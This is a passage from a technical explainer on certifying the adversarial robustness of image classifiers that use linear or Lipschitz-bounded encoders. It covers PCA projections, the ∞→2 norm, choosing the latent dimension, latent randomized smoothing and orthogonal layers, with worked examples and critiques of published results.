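One way around this is to give the verifier the original cube and place the encoder in front of g as a linear layer. The verifier then works with the exact set without listing its faces, and it can still branch only on latent coordinates or neurons in g. However, every linear calculation again involves all n inputs. Another way, which takes less computation, is to keep the box and add a few inequalities from the formula for weighted sums. The weights of the first-layer neurons in g are a sensible choice for w, because the inequalities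 then give the exact range of each neuron's input. In the four-pixel case, one inequality on z₁ + z₂ would recover the full radius of 0.30.

### Choosing an encoder that loses less

These conversions take the encoder as given, but the divisor depends on the encoder's weights, so an engineer can also look for an encoder with a smaller divisor. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) do this in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* for certificates from randomized smoothing, which are ℓ2 radii.

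Their classifier has the form f(Πx), where Π is a projection matrix that maps an input to the nearest point of an r-dimensional subspace. For PCA, Π is the encoder followed by the decoder, so f(Πx) is the composite network with a built-in encoder.

The projection already helps with ℓ2 certificates. A smoothed classifier's radius is proportional to the noise level σ, but too much noise makes inputs unrecognisable. Gaussian noise on all n inputs has a typical length of σ√n, and projecting onto r components reduces this to about σ√r. For one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image, with 1,024 pixels and 200 components, the length falls from 32σ to about 14σ, so σ could be about 2.3 times as large for the same disturbance. In practice, the best results came from half that factor, which raises σ by only 13%. Awasthi and colleagues also show that adding noise to the whole image and then projecting it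 is equivalent to adding noise inside the subspace, so existing smoothing code needs only one extra linear layer.

When at least 35% of CIFAR-10 test images were certified at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, clean accuracy was about 65% with the projection and about 50% with an earlier training method by Hadi Salman and co-workers, which uses no projection. The earlier method was better at very small radii, which is expected because the projection discards some useful information.

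### The ∞→2 norm

To convert an ℓ2 radius into an ℓ∞ radius, Awasthi and colleagues use the ∞→2 norm of the projection:

‖Π‖∞→2 = the largest value of ‖Πv‖₂ over all v with ‖v‖∞ ≤ 1.

This is the greatest Euclidean length that can survive the projection when each input changes by at most 1. If f(Πx) is robust at x up to an ℓ2 radius R, it is robust up to an ℓ∞ radius of

R / ‖Π‖∞→2.

For the proof, suppose a change v with no entry larger than ε in absolute value alters the class. Projecting a second time has no effect, so the projected change Πv alters the class in the same way: f(Π(x + Πv)) = f(Π(x + v)). But Πv has ℓ2 length at most ε‖Π‖∞→2. If this bound is less than R, the class change contradicts the ℓ2 certificate.

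The norm lies between √r and √n. It is at most √n because a projection never lengthens a vector and v has length at most √n. It is at least √r because, when each entry of v is chosen at random to be 1 or −1, the average of ‖Πv‖₂² is exactly r, so at least one choice of v gives ‖Πv‖₂ ≥ √r. A projection that keeps r of the pixels has norm √r, and one that keeps all n has norm √n.

The ∞→2 norm equals the largest ℓ1 norm of any unit vector in the subspace, whereas the PCA lemma uses only the k unit vectors that serve as axes. The ∞→2 norm is therefore at least maxᵢ ‖pᵢ‖₁, and rotating the axes within the subspace doesn't change it. A unit vector with only s nonzero weights has an ℓ1 norm of at most √s, so to keep the ∞→2 norm small, the subspace should consist of vectors that concentrate their weight on few inputs.

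### Finding the projection and proving its norm

Awasthi (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations*, had already studied this search with three co-authors. Finding the best projection is NP-hard, and the approximation algorithm in that work relies on a procedure too slow for practical use. The 2020 method replaces it with a heuristic based on sparse PCA, a version of PCA that penalises nonzero weights so that each direction uses few inputs. For a target of k dimensions, the program tries several values of r and does the following for each:

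1. It takes the first r ordinary principal components, which capture the largest share of the variation.
2. It removes this part from the data and runs sparse PCA on the remainder to find k − r more directions.
3. It combines the two sets into one projection and calculates an upper bound on the ∞→2 norm.
4. It keeps the projection if its bound is the smallest so far and its reconstruction error is below a chosen limit.

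The sum of two projection matrices is itself a projection only if their subspaces are at right angles, and sparse PCA does not guarantee this. Since the proof of the conversion depends on Π being a projection, it is safer to compute perpendicular axes for the combined subspace and build Π from those.

A heuristic is acceptable for the search because a poor projection only weakens the certificate. For the norm, trying many changes v and reporting the longest result gives only a lower bound, and dividing by too small a value makes the claimed radius too large. Since calculating the norm exactly is NP-hard, the method needs a provable upper bound.

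Such a bound comes from a list of nonnegative numbers y₁, …, yₙ for which

‖Πv‖₂² ≤ y₁v₁² + … + yₙvₙ² for every v.

If no entry of v is larger than 1, the right-hand side is at most y₁ + … + yₙ, so the norm is at most the square root of that sum. The inequality can be checked for a given list by confirming that diag(y₁, …, yₙ) − Π has no negative eigenvalue. Setting every yⱼ to 1 always works and gives √n again.

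The algorithm improves on this by adjusting the list of weights in rounds. It starts with equal weights that add up to n and finds the smallest multiple of them that satisfies the inequality, which takes one eigenvalue computation. The same computation returns a change v for which the inequality is tight. The algorithm then raises the weight of each input where v exceeds the limit of 1 and lowers the other weights. Every round produces a valid bound, so the algorithm can stop after any round and keep the best one. The bound from the best possible list overestimates the norm by at most a factor of √(π/2), or about 1.25, so the resulting radius is at least about 80% of the attainable one.

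On random matrices with 4,500 rows, the algorithm took about 519 seconds, compared with 5,580 for a commercial solver, and the two results were within 0.5% of each other. The norm doesn't depend on the input x, so an engineer needs to compute it only once for each encoder.

### What the method achieved

Awasthi and colleagues projected each colour channel of the CIFAR images onto 200 dimensions. The general divisor for these images is √3,072, or about 55.4.

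| Channels projected | Norm bound, CIFAR-10 | Norm bound, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 17.45 | 17.22 |
| Green | 17.51 | 17.33 |
| Blue | 17.39 | 17.37 |
| All three together | 30.22 | 29.97 |

An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 therefore converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.033 instead of 0.018. Another projection of the same rank could increase this only slightly, because any projection onto 600 dimensions in total has a norm of at least √600, or 24.5. Certified accuracy was also higher than with Salman's method over a range of training settings, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the smaller divisor from the projection's benefit for ℓ2 certificates.

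The researchers first converted each image with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), so these ℓ∞ radii apply to DCT coefficients, not pixels. Each coefficient is the strength of one wave pattern in the image, from uniform brightness to fine detail, and the certificate allows every coefficient to change by up to ε. The transform preserves Euclidean length, so ℓ2 radii are the same for pixels and coefficients, but ℓ∞ radii are not. For example, brightening one whole channel by 0.01 per pixel changes a single coefficient by 0.01 × √1,024 = 0.32, which is far outside a certified radius of 0.033.

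Representing images by DCT coefficients instead of pixels probably accounts for much of the gain. Photographs vary widely in overall brightness, so almost any accurate projection will keep that direction. In pixels, uniform brightness has equal weight on all n inputs, and projecting onto a subspace that contains it has an ∞→2 norm of exactly √n. In the DCT representation, the same direction in one channel is a single coefficient and has an ℓ1 norm of 1. The gain is consistent with proofs, which Awasthi and colleagues cite, that randomized smoothing can't avoid the √n loss for ℓ∞ radii in the worst case, because the method relies on data with a more favourable structure.

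Awasthi and colleagues defend the DCT description with a visual experiment. They altered randomly chosen DCT numbers while keeping every pixel within 0.09 of its original value. Putting the whole change into one DCT number produced a visible pattern, and spreading it over more numbers made the pattern harder to see. A small pixel change can therefore be visible, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden may have to keep DCT changes small too. However, some invisible attacks may still fall outside the certified DCT radius. For an attacker limited only by how much each pixel can change, the certificate still has to use the pixel version of the norm.

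The researchers also tested their search for projections on speech recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, but they did not train or certify a speech classifier. In six trials on short sound frames of 1,200 numbers each, 200-dimensional projections had norms between 21.3 and 24.4, compared with √1,200 = 34.6, and a projection error of about 5%. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (2020) wrote that the method was clever but unlikely to work on complex datasets such as ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and gave no experiment in the published comment to support that prediction.

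### The conversion step by step

The right divisor depends on the norm of the latent certificate and the norm of the input claim. For an encoder with perpendicular components of length 1, the divisors are:

| Latent certificate | For an input ℓ2 radius | For an input ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ radius | 1 | maxᵢ ‖pᵢ‖₁ |
| ℓ2 radius | 1 | ‖Π‖∞→2 |

To certify the composite network at an input x:

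1. Write the whole encoder as one matrix, including any rescaling of the pixels, and fix the units in which ε will measure a change. If the rows do not have length 1 or are not at right angles, the ℓ∞-to-ℓ∞ formula still holds, but the other three entries in the table do not.
2. Choose the norm of the input claim. For an ℓ2 claim, use the latent radius unchanged and stop here.
3. For an ℓ∞ claim with a verifier that accepts boxes, add up the absolute weights in each row over all n inputs. Choose a target ε and check g on the box that extends ε‖pᵢ‖₁ from e(x) in coordinate i. If g keeps the same class throughout, h is robust at x up to ε.
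4. If the check is inconclusive, tighten the box with the limits on pixel values, add inequalities for the first-layer neurons of g, or put the encoder in front of g and verify the exact zonotope. If the verifier finds a latent point with a different class, test whether a permitted input can produce it before concluding that h is not robust.
5. If the latent certificate is an ℓ2 radius, compute a list y₁, …, yₙ for Π, confirm the eigenvalue condition, and divide the radius by the square root of the list's total.
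6. Round box widths and divisors up and the final radius down, so that rounding errors cannot enlarge the claim. State the radius with its norm, its units and the description of the input (pixels or DCT numbers) to which it applies.

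## Choosing the latent dimension: accuracy against verification cost

The conversion formula works for any number of components k, but a larger k gives the latent network g more information about each input and the verifier a larger space to search. The extra information matters because certified accuracy counts only inputs that the composite network h classifies correctly. Certified accuracy therefore can't exceed clean accuracy, even for a constant classifier, which is robust at every radius.

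A tighter ceiling is accuracy under attack, the share of test inputs that h still classifies correctly after an attack program has searched for a harmful change. Certified accuracy can't exceed it because a proof rules out every attack. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists all three figures for several CIFAR-10 classifiers. One of them, trained with the SABR method, had 52.0% clean accuracy, 35.7% accuracy under attack and 35.3% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Even a perfect verifier could have added only 0.4 percentage points, so nearly all of the lost accuracy came from the network.

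### Accuracy and tree size on MNIST

Nolte and colleagues trained small ReLU networks, with five layers of ten neurons each, on PCA-encoded MNIST digits. They trained for five epochs, or passes through the training images, and averaged the results over six runs.

| Inputs to the network | Test accuracy | Nodes in the decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 components | 46% | 51 |
| 6 components | 74% | about 4,600 |
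| About 78 components (a tenfold reduction) | about 90% | not reported |
| 784 pixels | 91% | not reported |

With two components, certified accuracy can't exceed 46%, however good the verifier is. The 91% in the last row is due more to the tiny networks and short training than to any limit of PCA. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons reached at least 97% whenever it received more than 25 components. A wider network may therefore need far fewer than 78 components, but it would also be harder to verify.

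The verifier builds a decision tree from g. An inner node might test whether 0.8z₁ − 0.3z₂ exceeds 0.5. Some tests determine whether a ReLU neuron receives a positive input, and others compare the scores of two classes. Each path ends at a terminal marked 1 if the resulting class is correct and 0 if it is wrong. When the latent space has two dimensions, each path corresponds to one polygon in the latent plane. The verifier deletes paths whose inequalities contradict each other and merges identical subtrees.

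Each tree covers only a box around the latent point of one image. If g gives the correct class everywhere in the box, the tree collapses to a single terminal. The 51-node tree comes from an image of a 9 that failed this check. The 4,600-node tree comes from an image of a 1, and Nolte and colleagues don't report whether it passed. Because the trees differ in both k and the image used, comparing them can't establish how fast tree size grows with k.

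### How cost grows with k

When the first layer has only ten neurons, reducing the number of inputs lowers the maximum number of linear pieces only if fewer than ten inputs remain. With two components, each first-layer neuron switches on or off along a line, and ten lines cut a plane into at most 56 regions. In six dimensions, the maximum is 848. In ten or more, it is 2^10 = 1,024, because each neuron is either on or off. The later layers receive only the first layer's ten outputs, so the maximum for the whole network also stops depending on k once k reaches ten. Going from 784 inputs to 78 therefore leaves that maximum unchanged. It may still reduce how far each neuron's input can move, and it makes each linear calculation smaller, but the size of that benefit can't be determined from the MNIST results.

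Wider networks get harder to verify with each added input dimension. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) analyzes ReLU networks with d inputs, ℓ layers and n hidden neurons. Checking every linear piece takes on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, apart from a polynomial factor. With two layers and 100 neurons, each extra input multiplies this bound by 100. The paper proves that no algorithm can do essentially better in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that certain logic problems require exponential time. It also proves that the problem can be NP-hard even with a single input if the number of layers is unlimited. A small k therefore guarantees fast verification only if g is also shallow.

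Experiments on trained networks show a similar decline. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) tests systems that encode a message as a short list of numbers for transmission. The better of two verifiers proved half of the properties with 16 latent numbers, 13 properties with 32, and one with 64. An attack program could violate slightly fewer properties as the dimension grew, falling from 106 to 95 to 91. The networks had not become easier to fool, so the drop in proofs probably reflects the limits of the verifiers.

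### Retraining behind the encoder

The accuracies at two and six components are for latent networks trained on encoded digits. Inserting PCA in front of an already trained f gave much lower accuracy at small k, because the encoder removes details that f learned to use. The weights of f can't adjust to the information that remains, as they would if the network were trained on encoded digits. As k grows, the reconstruction approaches the original image and the advantage of retraining disappears.

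A retrained network can still use the decoder. Al-Najjar and Megyeri (2022), in *PCA improves the adversarial robustness of neural networks*, trained some networks on latent points and others on reconstructed images. Reconstructed images suit convolutional networks, which detect patterns among neighbouring pixels and can't do this with a list of PCA coordinates.

### What a counterexample at δ = 0.3 establishes

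With the divisor of about 20 given earlier for MNIST, a latent radius of δ = 0.3 converts to an ℓ∞ input radius of 0.3/20 = 0.015, or about four of the 255 steps of grey. Al-Najjar and Megyeri attacked their MNIST networks with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Certifying that radius would require δ = 0.1 × 20 = 2. With six components, the box for δ = 2 has about 88,000 times the volume of the box for δ = 0.3.

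A box this large can also make proofs impossible. If the latent points of two digits from different classes differ by at most 2δ in every coordinate, their boxes overlap, and at most one of the digits can be certified. For δ = 2, this limit is 4. MNIST digits have a standard deviation of only about 2 along each of the first two components, so most pairs of digits fall within the limit.

Nolte and colleagues describe robustness around their image of a 9 as "accurately disproven" at δ = 0.3, but then write that this implies the full network is robust at 0.015. The journal version repeats this wording. The inference is wrong because the conversion formula needs a proof that g keeps its class throughout the latent box, and the verifier found a point there where the class changes. That point doesn't prove failure at 0.015 either, because the images within 0.015 of the original may all map elsewhere.

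When the latent check fails, h may or may not be robust, and the earlier four-pixel encoder gives an example of each. The input (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1) has latent point (1.0, 0.8), and a latent radius of 0.6 converts to an input radius of 0.3. Suppose g outputs "class A" when z₁ + z₂ exceeds 1. The corner (0.4, 0.2) of the latent box is in class B, so the latent check fails, but h is robust at 0.3 because the true input radius is 0.4. If g instead outputs "class A" when z₂ exceeds 0.3, the check fails at the same corner, and h is not robust at 0.3 because the true input radius is 0.25.

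To get a definite result from a latent counterexample z′, an engineer can lift it to a full-size input:

x′ = x + (z′₁ − z₁)p₁ + … + (z′ₖ − zₖ)pₖ, where z = e(x).

Since the components have length 1 and are at right angles, e(x′) = z′, so h(x′) = g(z′), which is the wrong class. The change has ℓ2 size ‖z′ − z‖₂, which is at most δ√k, and no shorter change can reach z′ because the encoder never lengthens an ℓ2 distance. For k = 2 and δ = 0.3, this size is at most 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42.

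The ℓ∞ size, the largest absolute entry of x′ − x, is easy to compute, but neither δ nor the ℓ2 limit determines it. An ℓ2 change of 0.42 over 784 pixels has a root-mean-square size of 0.42/28 = 0.015 per pixel, which matches the converted radius only by coincidence. Individual pixels can change by much more. Nolte and colleagues show an altered 9 that looks almost identical to the original but that h classifies as a 5. This is good evidence that h is fragile near that image, but they don't report the largest pixel change.

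A lifted image can also contain pixel values below 0 or above 1, which no real image has. *Towards Formal Explainability* (Schlüter, 2025), a thesis from the same research group, requires all 784 pixels to stay between 0 and 1 when it examines two-dimensional slices of a classifier's input space. Clipping an invalid image to that range is riskier because it can move the image's latent point, so the engineer must run h on the clipped image again.

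The decision tree is enough to determine whether h is robust at 0.015. Each path to a 0 terminal is a list of linear inequalities in the latent coordinates, which are linear in the pixels. For each such path, a linear program can find the smallest t for which some valid image satisfies the inequalities and differs from x by at most t in every pixel. If this t is above 0.015 for every path, h is robust at 0.015, because the tree covers every latent point that an image within that radius can produce. Otherwise, apart from ties on a boundary, the linear program returns an adversarial image. For a 51-node tree, this calculation should be quick.

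The published experiments contain one refutation at k = 2, one tree without a verdict at k = 6, and no robustness proof. Nolte and colleagues report no certified accuracy over a test set and no verification at about 78 components, where accuracy recovers. Their theorem shows that a certificate for h is possible in principle, but the experiments don't show that the method can produce certificates for an accurate MNIST classifier.

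### Variance retained is not class information retained

A common way to choose k is to keep enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 95%. The resulting k depends on how one calculates variance. Al-Najjar and Megyeri report that MNIST requires 53 components for 90% of the variance and 103 for 95%, compared with the 86 and 153 given earlier. They apparently don't subtract the average image, so the average image counts as variance that the first component explains. By their method, 16 components are enough for 90% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format.

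A more serious problem is that PCA doesn't use the class labels. Suppose each input consists of two independent numbers. The first is the brightness of the scene, with a standard deviation of 10, and the second is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, which are equally common. The first principal component is brightness, which keeps 100/101, or 99%, of the variance, but a classifier given only this component does no better than guessing.

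Photographs have a similar problem. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) trained and tested a network on TinyImageNet photographs projected onto selected principal components. Accuracy was 45% with the top components that hold 90% of the variance, and 55% with the bottom components that hold only 20%.

Balestriero and LeCun also calculated how well a linear model can predict the class labels from the first k principal components. For images without backgrounds, k could be as low as 20% of the input dimension with little loss. CIFAR-100 needed more components than CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs but only ten classes. For TinyImageNet, the measure rose only in proportion to k until PCA kept every dimension. MNIST digits have plain black backgrounds, which favours PCA, so the tenfold reduction there may not carry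 over to photographs.

However, a low-variance direction can be informative and still allow only a small certified radius, because a small perturbation can move an input from one class to the other. In the two-number example, a classifier that uses the second number is always correct, but its ℓ2 radius is at most 1 because the classes are only 2 apart. The choice of encoder should therefore account for both how well a direction separates the classes and how far apart it places them.

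Estimates of the data's dimension don't determine k either. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* puts the dimension of natural images at about 10 by one measure and 24 by another. The first measure, the participation ratio, depends only on how variance is distributed among directions, so it has the same limitation as PCA. The second is based on distances between neighbouring images. A curved set of images may have only 24 directions of variation near any one point but extend into many more overall, and a linear encoder needs enough components for all of them.

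### What learned encoders change

An encoder trained with the class labels can keep the directions that separate the classes. Al-Najjar and Megyeri compared PCA with a linear projection that the network learned during training. With few latent coordinates, the learned projection gave higher clean accuracy, but the difference shrank when they added hidden layers. PCA gave higher accuracy under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Its advantage under ℓ∞ attacks largely disappeared when they trained the networks on attacked images.

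They also found that robustness was highest at an intermediate latent dimension, most clearly on Fashion-MNIST. They measured robustness with attacks, which can miss adversarial examples, so a different dimension may give the highest certified accuracy.

Deeper encoders can reduce the latent dimension much further. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies PCA to the 512 features that a trained image classifier, ResNet18, computes before its final layer. Keeping 16 components lowered accuracy only from 86.84% to 86.80%, and two other classifiers needed 14 and 15 components. PCA works well here because training with labels has arranged the features by class. For certification, however, the encoder includes all the earlier layers of ResNet18, so obtaining an input radius from the 16-dimensional latent space requires a bound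 on how much those layers can amplify a change in the input.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) controls the encoder's stretching during training, then freezes the encoder and fits a simple final classifier, such as a linear one, to its outputs. For a linear classifier, the latent radius has a simple formula, so verification takes little compute even when k is large. The choice of k then depends mainly on accuracy, although limiting the encoder's stretching also usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

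Methods of this kind already work on harder datasets. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* reports higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than earlier methods from a published benchmark, at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. On ImageNet, its method was competitive with the best of those methods and ran 9 to 12 times as fast as the leading ones based on diffusion models. It calculates the latent radius from a formula, so these results don't show that a branch-and-bound verifier could handle the same latent spaces.

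### A procedure for choosing k

As the latent dimension k increases, clean accuracy usually rises quickly with the first few components and then levels off, while proofs become harder to find. Certified accuracy will therefore often peak at an intermediate k, which the engineer has to find by measurement.

1. Fix the input radius ε and its norm, the lowest acceptable clean accuracy, and the verifier's time limit per input. Set aside some validation images and keep the test images for the end.
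2. Choose widely spaced values of k, such as 2, 6, 10, 16, 25, 50 and 100. Fit the encoder on the training images only. A single PCA with 100 components supplies all the smaller encoders. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) includes a similar comparison of dimensions for smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.
3. Train g behind each encoder with several random seeds. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) identifies large differences in certified robustness between seeds, so a single run could make a poor k look good. Drop any k whose clean accuracy is too low, because no verifier can compensate for that.
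4. Attack the complete network h, including the encoder, on the validation images. This gives an upper limit on certified accuracy at ε.
5. Run the verifier on the same images, converting ε to a latent set as described earlier. Count an image only if h classifies it correctly and the verifier finishes the proof in time. When the verifier finds a latent counterexample, lift it before treating it as a failure of h.
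6. Compare the three accuracies. If clean accuracy is low, increase k or train the encoder with labels. If accuracy falls sharply under attack, train g for robustness or try fewer components. If many images survive the attack but get no proof, reduce k, make g smaller or use a tighter latent set.
7. Choose the k with the highest average certified accuracy, and prefer the smaller k when two results are too close to separate. With 500 validation images and a certified accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. Then measure the chosen network once on the test images, because the best of many validation results tends to be partly luck.

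## Nonlinear encoders with a bounded Lipschitz constant

For a linear encoder, an engineer can calculate the exact stretching factor from the weights. A nonlinear encoder, such as the first half of an image classifier, may stretch distances by different amounts around different inputs. The conversion rule given earlier, which divides the latent radius by L, works for both. Suppose that g gives one class to every latent point within distance R of e(x), and that

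‖e(y) − e(x)‖ ≤ L‖y − x‖ for every input y within R/L of x.

Then h assigns the same class to every input within R/L of x, because each such input's latent point is at most L × R/L = R from e(x).

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* proves the rule for any pair of distance measures and calls it "somewhat trivial". The hard part is finding an L that is both valid and small. The Lipschitz bound only has to hold for pairs of inputs that include x, so an engineer can use a local constant, which is often smaller than the global one. If the local constant is valid only within distance ρ of x, the certified radius is the smaller of ρ and R/L.

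An encoder with a smaller L does not necessarily give a larger radius R/L, because R can shrink too. For example, dividing every latent coordinate by 10 divides both L and R by 10, so R/L stays the same. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers* points out that a stricter limit on L during training also pulls the latent points of different classes together, which reduces R.

### Adding noise after the encoder

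Randomized smoothing usually sends about 100,000 noisy copies of each image through the whole network. Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, reduce this work by adding the noise partway through:

1. Split the network into an encoder e and a latent classifier c.
2. Run the encoder once on the image x to get e(x).
3. Add Gaussian noise to e(x) many times and run only c on the noisy copies. The latent network g returns the class with the most votes.
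4. Calculate the latent radius R from the vote shares with the usual smoothing formula.
5. Divide R by the encoder's Lipschitz constant L, measured in the ℓ2 norm.

Their Theorem 1 mistakenly requires the classifier to have Lipschitz constant L, but the proof uses the encoder's constant. Suppose the encoder multiplies its input by 100 and the classifier has constant 1. As stated, the theorem would then convert a latent radius of 0.5 into an input radius of 0.5, but the correct radius is 0.005. The classifier doesn't need a known constant, because smoothing works with any classifier.

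Zeng and colleagues also argue that encoders with a Lipschitz constant of 1 are general enough. Any encoder with constant L is the same as multiplying the input by L and then applying an encoder with constant 1. They call the encoder with constant 1 orthogonal, meaning that it preserves distances, but they show only that it never increases them.

### Layers that cannot stretch distances

An encoder's Lipschitz constant L is at most the product of its layers' constants, so L is at most 1 if each layer's constant is at most 1. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. The layer is a linear map, and it preserves ℓ2 distances if its matrix Q is orthogonal (QᵀQ = I).

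Ordinary training would soon break that condition. The Cayley transform avoids this by letting training change a different matrix, A, with Aᵀ = −A, and calculating

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Since Aᵀ = −A, the transpose of Q is (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). The factors commute, so they cancel in QᵀQ and leave I. For example, if A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), then Q has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Q maps (2, 1) to (0.4, 2.2), and both vectors have length √5.

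The full matrix for a convolution with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 image has 65,536 rows, which makes it far too large to invert. If the image wraps around at its edges, a Fourier transform splits the convolution into 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64, one for each spatial frequency. The program applies the Cayley transform to each matrix and then applies the inverse Fourier transform to the results. Asher Trockman and Zico Kolter developed this construction. Zeng and colleagues explain it but build their own layers with code for a different construction.

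They use GroupSort instead of the ReLU between the convolutions. GroupSort divides the numbers into groups and sorts each group, so (3, 1) becomes (1, 3). Sorting two lists never moves them further apart, because it pairs large entries with large and small with small. The ReLU also has Lipschitz constant 1, but it weakens the signal by replacing negative numbers with zero. Brau and colleagues give the absolute value as an example of a function that ReLU layers with limited weights can't represent without shrinking gradients. GroupSort can, by sorting the pair (x, −x) into (−|x|, |x|).

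The networks also contain skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Simple addition could double the distance between two points, so Zeng and colleagues use a weighted average, α × output + (1 − α) × input, with α between 0 and 1. The Lipschitz constant of this average is at most α + (1 − α) = 1.

Zeng and colleagues describe the finished encoder as preserving all distances, but GroupSort maps both (3, 1) and (1, 3) to (1, 3), so the distance between them shrinks to zero. This doesn't affect the certificate, which requires only an upper limit on how much the encoder stretches distances. The same is true of an encoder that reduces the dimension.

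### How much radius the faster method loses

Zeng and colleagues varied how many layers of an 18-layer network they replaced with orthogonal ones. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with noise of σ = 0.25. With no layers replaced, the method is ordinary smoothing on the input.

| Layers replaced | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with smoothing | Average certified ℓ2 radius | Seconds per image |
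|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.15% | 80.78% | 0.472 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 93.15% | 80.18% | 0.478 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 91.26% | 79.70% | 0.475 | 10.4 |
| 9 | 86.92% | 77.56% | 0.444 | 7.9 |
| 13 | 79.40% | 71.32% | 0.387 | 6.1 |

Replacing nine layers cut certification time by about 30% and the average radius by 6%, while replacing thirteen cut the time by 45% and the radius by 18%. The drop in accuracy without noise suggests that the restricted layers are themselves harder to train or less expressive. At σ = 1.0, using nine orthogonal layers reduced the radius only slightly, from 0.532 to 0.524, and raised accuracy from 49.35% to 50.72%.

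The method was faster because the noisy copies passed through fewer layers, not because the encoder compressed the input. In the nine-layer CIFAR experiment, the latent space had 128 × 16 × 16 = 32,768 numbers, compared with 3,072 in the input. (The paper prints the product as 128 × 28 × 28, which would be 100,352.)

On ImageNet, with a larger network and σ = 0.25, certification time fell from 99.8 to 47.9 seconds per image. Accuracy fell from 73.89% to 69.69%, and the average radius fell from 0.654 to 0.532, a loss of 18.7%, although the paper's text gives 14.07%. Zeng and colleagues measured these radii on one image from each class. They report average radii but no certified accuracy at a fixed radius, so their tables don't show how many images would meet a required radius.

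A simpler way to save time is to use fewer noisy copies. If the baseline used 100,000 copies with a 0.1% error risk, the largest radius it could certify was about 3.81σ. Using 70,500 copies would save about as much time as replacing nine CIFAR layers, and would lower this maximum by 2%, to 3.72σ. On ImageNet, using 48,000 copies would match the latent method's time and lower the maximum by about 5%. These figures are calculated for images on which every copy gets the same vote, not averaged from measurements, but they suggest that latent smoothing has to beat a stronger baseline than the one in the published tables.

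Limiting the latent classifier's Lipschitz constant can further reduce the number of copies needed, though the certificate is sound without such a limit. In *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023) study networks that return a score between 0 and 1 for each class instead of a single vote. If a score has Lipschitz constant L, its variance under noise is at most σ²L², so they use the empirical Bernstein inequality, a confidence bound that is tighter when the observed variance is small. With 100,000 copies, a variance of 0.01 and a 0.1% chance that the bound fails, its margin of error is about 0.0014, compared with 0.0062 for Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance.

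### Limiting the whole network

If every layer has a known constant, a verifier for the latent network may be unnecessary. Let L be the constant of the function that maps an image to its class scores. An input change of ℓ2 size r can reduce the gap between the top two scores by at most √2Lr, so the answer stays the same up to a radius of

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2L).

A single run of the network gives both scores. Latent verification is still useful when restricting every layer would reduce accuracy too much, because it leaves the layers after the encoder unrestricted.

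Brau and colleagues describe three ways to restrict a layer. The simplest adds a training penalty for weight matrices that deviate from orthogonality. In practice this makes them only approximately orthogonal, so the engineer must still bound the trained layer's Lipschitz constant. The second parameterizes the matrix, for example with the Cayley transform, so that the bound holds for all parameter values. The third restricts the optimiser to orthogonal matrices. The recent network LipNeXt does this and scales to billions of parameters, but it replaces ordinary convolutions with image shifts because no method of this kind is available for convolution weights.

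A small Lipschitz constant isn't enough if the scores are close together, so training must also widen the gap between them. Newer training objectives do this, and some stop rewarding a wider gap on an image once its gap is large enough. More training data also helps. Brau and colleagues cite experiments on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

### Bounding L for an existing encoder

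Many engineers want to use an encoder that someone else trained without these restrictions. Computing its exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard for common networks, so they need an upper bound. They usually start by bounding each layer's constant and multiplying the bounds. In the ℓ2 norm, the constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector.

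The product is a valid upper bound but often a very loose one, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Each has constant 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged and have constant 1. For ten such pairs in a row, the product is about a million and the true constant is still 1.

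Even the exact Lipschitz constant can be too large to certify a useful radius. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary 56-layer classifier's score gap on one CIFAR-10 image falls from 10.2 to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. Its constant must therefore be at least 10.2/(0.07 × √2), or about 100. A network built with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 around the same image.

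The power method, a popular way to calculate a spectral norm, starts with a random vector and repeatedly turns it towards the direction that the matrix W stretches most. Stopping early gives too small a norm, and dividing by it makes the certified radius too large. For example, if W doubles the first coordinate and keeps the second, starting from (0.6, 0.8) gives estimates of 1.44, then 1.92, which approach the true norm of 2 from below.

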